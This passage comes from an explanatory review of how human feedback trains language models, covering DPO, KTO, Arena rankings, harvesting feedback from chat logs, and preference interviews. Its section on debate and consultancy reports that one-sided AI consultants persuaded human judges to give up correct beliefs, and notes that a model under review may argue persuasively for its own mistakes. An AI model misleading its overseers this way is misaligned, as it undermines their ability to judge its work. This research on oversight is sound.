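Preference strength can be used as a margin or as a weight in the loss. With a margin, the reward model has to score a response that annotators called much better about 3 points above the other, so the loss is high (2.13) even when the model correctly puts it 1 point ahead. With a weight, a "much better" verdict counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, and the loss in the same case is 0.94. The researchers suggest that weighting makes the reward model less sensitive to mistakes, which are more common among slight preferences.

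Models trained on ratings and on weighted comparisons score only 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, and the researchers treat the two formats as equal. Differences this small are unreliable because the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report. They later learned that 42 of their prompts overlapped with RewardBench prompts, mostly through shared stock phrases. Retraining without these prompts lowered the best score in the table from 93.7 to 93.3, a bigger change than the gap between the two formats.

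The gain from combining the formats is a little better supported. When the researchers replaced the real comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings, the four category scores averaged about 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. The annotators' comparisons therefore seem to have added information that the ratings lacked, but the evidence is a difference of less than one point on one benchmark.

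### Training on preference pairs directly

RLHF balances high rewards against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a parameter called β sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which pursues the same goal by training the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

It relies on a formula for the ideal model, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes as its starting point. If p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes response y, the ideal model writes it with probability

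p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] + β ln Z. Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with A as the winner, gives the DPO loss:

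loss = −ln σ(β ln[p(A)/p₀(A)] − β ln[p(B)/p₀(B)])

The reward of a response is now β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the model's probability of writing it. In the earlier example, where A won 75 of 100 comparisons, A's reward should exceed B's by ln 3. With β at 0.1, training has to multiply the odds of A against B by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. In a 200-word response, this takes a change of only about 6% per word.

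The loss depends only on the difference between A and B, so it can fall even if the model becomes less likely to write A, as long as B's probability falls more. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can leave a model more likely to write the response most people rejected than the one they preferred, if the starting model favoured it strongly enough. If the starting model was 100,000 times likelier to write B than A, multiplying the odds of A over B by 59,049 still leaves B more likely. With a 55–45 split, the odds change only about sevenfold, so the starting model's odds can easily outweigh a narrow majority.

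A reward model can also score new responses that the language model writes during training, whereas standard DPO learns only from stored pairs. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using their own data. On Arena Hard, a test in which GPT-4 judges responses to difficult prompts, the starting model scored 55.7 and the best DPO version scored 52.9, while two versions trained with their reward model scored 58.6 and 85.0. The version that scored 85.0 wrote much longer responses, but it also had a clear lead on another test that corrects for length. All these scores came from LLM judges, so they don't show how much people would have preferred the result.

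### Learning from a single thumbs up or down

Bradley–Terry and DPO both need pairs of responses, but a user who presses thumbs down has usually seen only one. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, for such cases. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and are more sensitive to losses.

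KTO starts, like DPO, from how much likelier the model has become to write a response, r = ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]. In place of a second response it uses a reference point z, which measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point. The loss depends on which button the user pressed:

thumbs up: loss = λ_up × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

thumbs down: loss = λ_down × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

A liked response has to become more likely by more than the model's general drift, and a disliked one has to stay below it. Computing z exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The curve σ is almost flat at both ends, so a response far from the reference point barely changes the model. This limits the damage from a mistaken thumbs down, but it may also keep the model from learning from correct labels that are hard to fit.

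The weights λ_up and λ_down compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. If there are ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ_up 10 to 15 times as large as λ_down. But KTO does not correct for strict and lenient users. Its reference point depends on the model rather than on the user, so a user who approves of everything still makes bad responses look good.

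The results are encouraging, although the main experiments used existing preference pairs instead of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers labelled the winner of each pair as good and the loser as bad. In one test they trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on comparisons that volunteers had made for the OpenAssistant project. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' responses against reference responses. The DPO version won 60.0% of the time and the KTO version 65.2%. With only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, KTO won 63.1%. The margins of error were almost 4 points either way, so the last result shows that KTO can work without pairs but not that it beats DPO.

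A response that loses a comparison may still be good, whereas a user who presses thumbs down has probably found something wrong. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback could therefore be more informative than labels derived from comparisons, or less informative if users press the button carelessly. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, and DPO when a developer has preference pairs with few errors and contradictions. For ratings, they suggest treating scores above a threshold as thumbs up and the rest as thumbs down, and giving extreme scores more weight.

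### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model can rank language models as well as train them. Its best-known use for ranking is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to the site writes a prompt and sees responses from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting.

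Arena once used Elo, and the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that the ranking then depended on a setting for how much each win or loss counts. Arena now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. It estimates one strength for each AI model, rather than a reward for each response, by finding the strengths that best explain who won. A "both are bad" vote can't lower both strengths, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between them.

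Visitors may also vote for a response because it is longer or better formatted. In *Does style matter?*, LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site, added these features to the calculation:

P(A wins) = σ(strength_A − strength_B + γ × style difference)

γ measures how much a feature sways voters, so the strengths no longer have to include that effect. LMSYS measured the difference in length as a share of the combined length, so that 20 extra words matter more in a short response than in a long one. It did the same for headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

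This adjustment can overcorrect. A response may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and voters who prefer it for that reason are rewarding substance. LMSYS acknowledged that it could not separate the effects of length and substance without experiments that deliberately vary length. In August 2025, Arena returned its leaderboard for search-based answers to the unadjusted method because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Scale AI's rival leaderboard also adjusts for loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

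Arena has since changed how it selects and weights votes. It limits repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which someone tries to find out a model's name. It also removes voters whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Votes on rarely shown pairings count for more, so that popular models don't dominate the calculation. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes on comparisons it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. In these comparisons, voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now corrects for both tendencies in the same way as it does for style.

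Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Companies may test several unreleased versions anonymously. If they release the one with the highest score, some of its lead may be luck, so Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

Small differences in rank mean little. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, the software behind LMArena's leaderboards, the top model scores 1,124 and the tenth 1,061, which on the Elo scale means the first would beat the tenth only about 59% of the time. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the margins of error. The second model in the example scores 1,098, with a margin from 1,082 to 1,114. One model is clearly above it and four others have margins that overlap its own, so its true rank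 among these ten could be anywhere from 2nd to 6th.

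## Collecting judgements while people talk to the model

Arena's visitors stop chatting to vote, but people also judge a model's replies in the messages they write next. In a commissioned collection of these judgements, the developer recruits reviewers, gives them a task and asks for feedback at each turn. In a harvested collection, people use the model for their own purposes, and the developer searches the logs for feedback.

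### Commissioned conversations

A commissioned session starts with a task, such as finding out from a chatbot how to take a painkiller safely. The reviewer writes a message, reads the reply and says whether it was satisfactory. If it wasn't, the reviewer also explains what was wrong. The model then tries again or the conversation moves on, and the reviewer judges the next reply in the same way. Because the reviewer judges every reply, the developer doesn't have to guess whether a lack of comment means that a reply was satisfactory.

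The developer can also choose what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who sees the full medicine leaflet can notice that a summary omits the maximum dose, which an ordinary user might miss. But reviewers have no real stake in the answer, so someone without a headache may accept advice that would frustrate a patient. Reviewers who have to comment at every turn may also start complaining about minor flaws.

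Required comments are much easier to interpret than ordinary messages. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) trained a program to predict whether a person was satisfied with a chatbot's reply, and tested it on FITS, a dataset in which crowdworkers had to write feedback on bad replies. The program was about 75% accurate when given only the conversation and the reply, and about 95% accurate when also given the person's next message. For a chatbot's ordinary users, who didn't have to comment on bad replies, adding the next message raised the program's score on a related measure only from 65 to 71. The program had not been trained on those conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

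### Consent and personal data

Harvesting feedback from conversations first requires users' permission. Much of the research uses two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. According to Liu and colleagues, people in WildChat got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. The LMSYS conversations come from the site now called Arena, where people go to test models, so they are shorter and contain more odd or ill-defined requests. A developer who wants to know how people use a chatbot at work would learn more from WildChat.

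People can also volunteer conversations they have had elsewhere. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a plugin that lets users contribute their chats and give a whole conversation a thumbs up or down. On one chat interface, they can also rate each reply as it arrives, which saves them from rereading the conversation later.

Before people agree, they need to know whether anyone will read their conversations, train a model on them or publish them, and whether pressing a rating button changes any of this. A provider may have different terms for rated conversations, so someone who has opted out of training should check whether the opt-out still applies after a thumbs down.

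The developer should remove personal data before sharing the logs with annotators or an outside company's model. Software can find email addresses and phone numbers by their format, but it may miss an identifying remark such as "my sister runs the only pharmacy in the village". Replacing each name with a consistent placeholder works better than deleting it, because a complaint that the model confused two people makes no sense once both names are gone.

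Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, grouped WildChat messages by user and had a model summarise what each person liked. These profiles help separate personal taste from general faults, but they can reveal more about someone than any single chat.

### Finding the feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) first removed LMSYS conversations with only one user message, since these contain no follow-up. They gave the rest to a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with descriptions of five kinds of feedback, and asked it to quote any words that contained feedback and name the kind. A script then discarded every answer whose quoted words did not appear in the user's messages, in case the model had made them up.

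To test the method, one of the researchers read 223 conversations and found 101 cases of feedback. Mixtral marked 134 passages, but only 58 matched the researcher's. By the researcher's standard, it missed 43 cases, and more than half of the passages it marked were wrong. It named the right kind of feedback in only 38 cases. Some of the errors were debatable. For example, one user asked how the model worked and then whether they could build it on their own computer. Mixtral labelled the second question a request for clarification, while the researcher considered it a new request.

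The descriptions were essential. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral to find any sign of satisfaction and score it from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, and none matched. It often picked the user's original request, which came before there was anything to judge. Asking it to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave the top score more than 96% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tried a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, and put worked examples in the prompt. They compared its answers with their own annotations of every follow-up message in 108 conversations. About 61% of the messages it marked did contain feedback, but it found only 36% of the messages that did. Both models are old, and current ones may do better. People don't fully agree on whether a message contains feedback either. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.65 in the 2024 study and 0.70 in Liu and colleagues' study.

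A developer should annotate a few hundred messages by hand before trusting an automatic count. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their method on 334,319 conversations and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback. If the error rate in their test held for all of these, a human annotator would accept about 75,000.

### Sorting it into kinds

The five kinds of feedback appear below, each with the number of cases the researcher found by hand and an invented example about the leaflet summary.

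| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Summarise the leaflet for someone about to take the tablets" | 37 |
| Request for clarification | "Is that per day or per dose?" | 24 |
| Correction | "You left out the maximum dose, please add it" | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

A rephrasing can be hard to spot because it looks like an ordinary request unless one also reads the message before it.

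Requests for clarification are the most disputed kind. Don-Yehiya and colleagues class them as negative because the missing information should have been in the first reply. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) class relevant follow-up questions as positive because they take them as a sign that the user is engaged. "Is that per day or per dose?" could therefore be labelled negative in one dataset and positive in the other. The choice also affects how much positive feedback a dataset contains. Only about 1% of the follow-ups that Peng and colleagues first examined contained open praise, but after they added engagement and other indirect signs, roughly three in ten of their final 186,000 labels were positive.

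The taxonomy used in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) classifies follow-ups by whether they extend the task, retry it, ask for a variant or start something new. A developer can count the retries without guessing whether people who extend a task are pleased or disappointed.

Some feedback is clear but misguided. Users complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues had the language model that sorted their feedback go back and check for such cases. It changed only 572 labels. With those changes, their smaller reward model preferred a justified refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%, but it preferred the helpful answer to a harmless request less often (72.0%, down from 97.0%). Liu and colleagues found that users also tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests, and that some used praise to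 coax it into harmful tasks.

The last step is to separate general faults from personal taste, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to do in their 2026 study. For example, when Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% seemed to like concise answers and 50% expansive ones. A developer who treated every "make it shorter" as a sign of a general fault would make the model worse for many other users.

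### How much feedback there is

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 cases of feedback by hand, in 77 conversations. They put the share of conversations with feedback at about 30%. The 77 are 35% of the 223 conversations they kept and 26% of the 300 they started with, before removing those that were offensive or not in English. All 300 had at least two user messages, so the share among all conversations would be lower. They cite an earlier count for the chatbot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019, which found 11 pieces of feedback in 100 conversations, even though the chatbot had made 48 errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally.

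Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had GPT-4o classify user messages in WildChat. Their percentages include the first message of each conversation, which can't contain feedback. The right-hand column leaves those messages out.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | |
| New request | 40.40% | 55.4% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 36.4% |
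| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 6.5% |
| Praise | 1.25% | 1.7% |

"Re-attempt with feedback" also covers messages that refine or build on the original request, so it doesn't follow that users criticise more than a third of replies. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had received 20 themes for a summer camp asked for 20 more and wanted them to be creative. In another, a user who had asked what hoods meant in a fictional world then asked how different social classes saw them. Neither user said the first answer was bad. A third, who wrote "i said 2000 + word" after receiving an essay, was clearly complaining.

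GPT-4o also had too little information to tell these cases apart reliably. It was given only the user's first request and the current message, so it couldn't determine whether the model's reply had a fault to complain about. Because it compared every message with the first request, it could also misclassify steady progress on a task as repeated attempts at it. This may partly explain why it put 83% of messages after the fifth turn in the category.

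Peng and colleagues used a stricter definition on the same collection. They had another model, gpt-oss-120b, sort 10,000 follow-ups, and it found criticism in about 17%, praise in 1% and neither in 82%. Liu and colleagues used a broad definition. They counted a request to label the y-axis of a plot as feedback, because it implies that the first plot fell short. They read a small sample of 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

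Estimates of how many follow-ups in one collection contain feedback range from under a fifth to nearly all, depending on what counts as feedback and who counts it. The studies agree that praise is rare. Jin and colleagues explain that satisfied users often leave without replying. Users who have given up do the same, so a search of follow-up messages misses both groups.

Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork. In a pilot described in *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported on their own conversations, 61.5% of which included a follow-up. They said the model had failed in 30% of the conversations with follow-ups and in 12% of those without. Failure was therefore more common when there was a follow-up, but participants did not report a failure in most of these conversations. One participant sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and added that about 10% of what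 the model wrote was inaccurate.

### Why people give little or poor feedback

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven of them regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. The researchers identified four barriers, each involving a failure by the model and a reaction by the user.

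The first problem is a lack of common ground. Ten of the 16 participants complained that the model lost track of what they wanted, and many responded by starting a new chat or doing the job themselves. The second is that claims are hard to verify. The model makes things up, and users in a hurry accept its answers without checking them. The third is communication. The model's replies rarely include clarifying questions, and users struggle to put the problem into words. One participant knew what they wanted but couldn't find wording that worked with the model. The fourth is the amount of information. The model does too little or too much, and users repeat the request without adding anything, which one participant admitted to doing "out of sheer laziness".

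Some of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which surveyed ChatGPT users about the thumbs and comment buttons, found a similar lack of awareness. Of those who explained why they had not submitted feedback, 27 people, or about a third, said they didn't know about the option.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with seven aids. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a turn, compare two versions side by side, or ask why the model had answered the way it did. They could also insert ready-made requests, get advice on a message before sending it, or open a "huddle", in which the model asked questions to help them work out what was wrong.

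Twenty people each wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The texts, such as a fellowship application, drew on the writer's own experience, so the model needed information only the writer had. The researchers then coded each feedback message.

| Measure, averaged over participants | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
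| Messages that said what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Messages that were clearly worded | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Characters per message | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clear wording were statistically significant. The model failed about as often on both screens, so its failures probably don't explain the gains. Some of the increase in length may come from the highlighted passages, which FeedbackGPT added to the user's message.

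Participants gave better feedback with FeedbackGPT but felt about as productive as they did with ChatGPT, rating their productivity at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively. Their ratings of the finished text were almost as close. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The participants were volunteers from technology companies and universities who already knew chatbots well, and people with less experience or patience might ignore the aids. The researchers did not train a model on the messages, so the gains in feedback quality may not carry over to training.

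Participants had all seven aids at once, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. Several credited the inline comments, which let them point at a problem instead of describing where it was. Another said the huddle had prompted them for details, which they then supplied.

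## Interviewing the reviewer, and letting the reviewer ask questions

The huddle in FeedbackGPT helped users who were already unhappy with a reply work out what was wrong. A preference interview starts earlier, with an interviewer, usually a language model, asking people what they want and why. A model then uses the transcript to predict how they would judge new items. Reviewers can also question a model, or hear two models argue, before giving a verdict. In both designs, the conversation comes before the judgement and may change it.

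### Predicting choices from an interview

People who describe their own preferences tend to leave things out. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of someone who says they enjoy tennis articles, which could mean match reports or advice on their serve. The researchers' method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), has a language model ask about such gaps:

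1. GPT-4 receives a description of the topic and the conversation so far, and writes the question whose answer should reveal the most that is new.
2. The person answers in their own words and GPT-4 writes the next question. This continues for five minutes.
3. The person answers yes or no to a set of new cases.
4. GPT-4 reads the transcript and estimates, for each case, the probability that the person said yes.

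If GPT-4 estimates a 0.8 probability that the person said yes, the prediction scores 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured how much the transcript improved this score, minute by minute, so a method that improved the score quickly did better than one that reached the same score late.

The researchers tested GATE on three topics: which online articles people would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked some people open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave others invented cases to judge. For comparison, another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences. On the articles topic, two more groups labelled existing articles, which they were given either at random or for variety. In all, 388 people took part.

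The interviews did better than written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons on the minute-by-minute measure and in six of ten on the final score. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, although the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance. On articles, the interviews led to significantly better predictions of people's choices than labelling did, especially when the questions were open-ended. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph. But each method had only about 20 to 30 people per topic, and the gains were smaller and less certain on a second measure, which covered only how well GPT-4 ranked the cases.

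GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A concrete case can bring out a preference that someone forgets when stating a general rule.

### A reward model for one person

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a conversation to build a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a software agent collect apples on a small grid shared with three other agents, and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

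The system first shows a few varied examples, and the participant says whether each is respectful and why. GPT-3.5 then guesses which features the participant is using, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others to consider. The participant responds, and goes through the examples again if their idea of respect has changed. GPT-3.5 next judges a second set of examples and asks about the one it is least sure of, using

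uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If GPT-3.5 gives one example a 90% probability of being respectful and another 55%, their uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.9, so it would ask the reviewer about the second. GPT-3.5 then labels new examples with the whole conversation in its context. It acts as the reward model, so the developer doesn't train anything.

This system matched participants' labels 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version without the reflective exchange reached 59%, as did a small neural network trained on 30 of the participant's own labels. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The neural network scored highest in that study, with 79%, compared with 65% for the reflective system and 53% for the version without reflection. The conversations took 18 minutes on average, whereas 30 labels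 would have taken about 7 minutes at the participants' usual pace.

The difference between the studies may come from how much people agreed. In the respect study, a network trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing, at 48%. In the driving study, such a network reached 77%, apparently because most people applied similar rules, which a network can learn from labels. This explanation is tentative because one study had nine people and the other had 21. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper on the same system, reports that no agents were trained with the reward models, so nobody has shown that an agent trained this way would behave more as its user wants.

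### Conversational surveys and ordinary forms

Larger experiments on interviewing come from opinion research, where people answer questions about politics or their lives instead of judging a model's responses. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2019) reported that a chatbot drew clearer, more specific and more relevant answers than a web form did. Language models have since made chatbots' follow-up questions more flexible.

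Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five versions of a survey on immigration and tariffs. Some people only picked answers from a scale, some also answered a fixed question about why they held their view, and the rest talked to an AI interviewer. People who talked to the interviewer gave answers more than twice as long as those who got the fixed question, with about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs. They also gave 0.6 to 0.8 more distinct reasons per topic.

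Participants took a median of about 7 minutes to finish the scale-only survey and 14.5 minutes to finish the longest interview version, and were paid $3 for either. Satisfaction barely differed, and only 10 people dropped out, all before they reached the interview. The participants were experienced, paid survey-takers, so unpaid chatbot users might be less patient.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, ran a similar experiment with 1,800 people and allowed the chatbot at most one follow-up per question. Requests for more detail made opinion answers more specific and better explained, but not more relevant or complete. The surveys took 6 minutes instead of 3. The first request for more detail raised the chance of dropping out by 2 to 3 percentage points. Later requests had no clear effect, perhaps because the people who disliked them had already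 left.

Longer interviews are more tiring. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had people in Germany complete both an AI interview and a standard survey on migration. Those who finished rated the interview as more engaging and said it captured their views better, but many still wanted the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. People who spoke produced about twice as many words as those who typed, 609 on average against 300, but dropout was highest among people who had to use voice.

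A human interviewer may also notice when to stop. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI-led and human-led chat interviews with 41 people. The AI-led interviews produced 65% more text, but 5 of the 20 people with an AI interviewer skipped questions, while none of the 21 with a human did. Some of the extra text reflects the number of follow-ups the researchers allowed. Changing the model can also change the interview. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with instructions written for GPT-4o, it asked too many questions and went off topic, so they went back to GPT-4o.

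### How the interviewer's wording affects the answer

Barari and colleagues also tested a chatbot that sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. When respondents explained their view of the economy, they accepted 96% of the reasons the chatbot suggested, but human coders agreed with only 67%. Coders put between 10% and 40% of answers under "none of the above", depending on the question, while respondents chose that option less than 5% of the time. The coders may have misread some answers, but the researchers think respondents mostly said yes to be agreeable.

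An interviewer would invite the same reaction by asking, "Is the problem that the leaflet summary leaves out the maximum dose?" Asking "What would a patient do after reading only this?" gives the reviewer less to agree with. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) told their AI interviewer to ask one question at a time and never to suggest possible answers, "not even a broad theme". People still wrote 142% more than in open text boxes. Blair and colleagues' system, by contrast, suggested features of respectful behaviour. Suggestions can help people who have overlooked something, but the developer then can't tell which ideas the reviewer would have had without them.

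### Hearing arguments before a verdict

Even a neutral interviewer can't help a reviewer who has never seen the leaflet, because that reviewer needs information. In a debate, two models defend different answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which the researchers choose so that it is correct half the time.

In early experiments, judges answered questions about a passage that the debaters could read but the judges could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes such studies, including one by Khan and colleagues in 2024, in which debate could beat consultancy because the debaters brought out evidence from the passage. In the leaflet case, a model arguing against the summary would have a reason to quote the missing warning, unlike a lone consultant defending the summary. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025),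 Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so the judges' accuracy fell as the consultants improved. Debate had a smaller advantage in later tests in maths, coding and logic.

Asking questions might protect a judge from a one-sided argument, but researchers use the word "consultancy" inconsistently. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses it only when the judge can ask follow-up questions, and calls one-sided argument without questions "propaganda". *Confirmation bias* defines consultancy only as an expert arguing for a single answer. A poor result for consultancy therefore doesn't show that questions are useless. To test whether questions help, researchers would have to give human judges the same consultant with and without the chance to ask them. The benchmark allows this comparison, but its judges were language models.

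*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both methods on people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, who judged whether claims about the disease were true.

| Judges | Exchange | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |

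Judges with mainstream views became less accurate after hearing a consultant, probably because arguments for false claims persuaded some of them to give up correct beliefs. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right. A reviewer who questions only the model being judged faces a similar risk, since that model may argue persuasively for its own mistakes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy also rose on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real effect. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. A developer who tests a debate format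 on LLM judges should therefore repeat the test with people.

### Does the conversation create the preference?

Claims about COVID-19 are true or false, so researchers can check whether a debate made people's beliefs more accurate. Most preferences can't be checked this way. If a reviewer doesn't care about tone at the start of an interview but does by the end, the interviewer may have uncovered an existing preference or created a new one.

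In Blair and colleagues' respect study, seven of the 21 participants went through the examples again because their definition had changed, and several said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. Everyone labelled the test cases after the conversation, so part of the 9-point gain may come from predicting opinions that the conversation had helped to form.

Austin and colleagues measured such changes by asking the same scale questions again later in the survey. The table gives the increase in the share of people who changed their answer, compared with people who had no follow-up.

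| Follow-up after the first answer | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed "why" question | 6 points | 3 points |
| AI interview | 13 points | 8 points |

After the interviews, answers also moved slightly towards the ends of the scale. About half of the extra change on immigration appeared when people only had to explain themselves, so the interviewer did not cause all of it. In another version, people talked to the interviewer before they first saw the scale. Their support for legal status for undocumented immigrants was 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their views on tariffs did not differ. The wording may have contributed, because only this group read "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through" before answering.

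Li and colleagues looked for a similar shift and found none. People whom GPT-4 had interviewed said yes to the test cases about as often as people who had written a paragraph. But this comparison could have missed a shift, because the second group had also just spent up to five minutes thinking about their preferences, and individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out in a group average.

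Blair and colleagues defend reflection with the psychological theory that people construct their preferences on the spot when they face something new. If so, a quick rating is also constructed. Bansal and colleagues' finding that ratings and comparisons gave different verdicts fits this view. A judgement made after considering more reasons may then be the better target, at least for a medical leaflet, where a first impression could miss a dangerous omission. But for the tone of a casual chatbot, the developer may want to predict the first impression. Austin and colleagues leave open which answer is the person's "true" attitude.

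Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Chopra and Haaland in which interviews about investing predicted people's choices in a survey eight months later. Interviews can therefore capture a lasting preference, but that preference could still have formed during the interview. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), subtitled "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies", is more sceptical. In that study, one set of follow-up questions came after the decisions to be predicted, so that the questions could not influence them.

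A better test would randomly assign reviewers to four groups. One would start rating immediately, and another would first spend ten minutes writing down what matters to them. The other two would spend the same time with interviewers who raise different concerns, such as missing warnings in one group and an unfriendly tone in the other. All four groups would rate the same new responses that day and again a month later. If interviews help people work out what they already care about, the two interviewed groups should give similar ratings. If the interviewer plants the preference, each group should mark down the fault its interviewer raised. The later ratings would show how long any effect lasts, but not whether the preference was the reviewer's own, because a planted preference could last too.

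Researchers could test directly whether interviews help reviewers notice omissions by deliberately removing information from some summaries. They could then count how many more of these omissions the reviewers catch after an interview, and how often they complain about summaries that have nothing missing.

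## Turning written replies into a training signal

Interview transcripts, written critiques and follow-up messages are text, but training changes a model by adjusting numbers. Every method therefore converts the text into numbers at some point, and the methods differ in how much of the text they use before converting it. If a user complains that a summary of a medicine leaflet left out the maximum dose, five methods would teach the model different things.

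| Method | What the model learns from "You left out the maximum dose" |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad label | To write that summary less often |
| Predicting the feedback | To foresee the complaint |
| Training on revisions | To write the summary that it produced after the complaint |
| Conditioning on feedback | Which summaries draw this complaint and which draw praise |
| Self-distillation | To avoid the words that became less likely once it had seen the complaint |

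### Reducing the reply to good or bad

A classifier can predict from the user's follow-up message whether they were satisfied. The prediction works like a thumbs up or down, so a developer can train on it with KTO.

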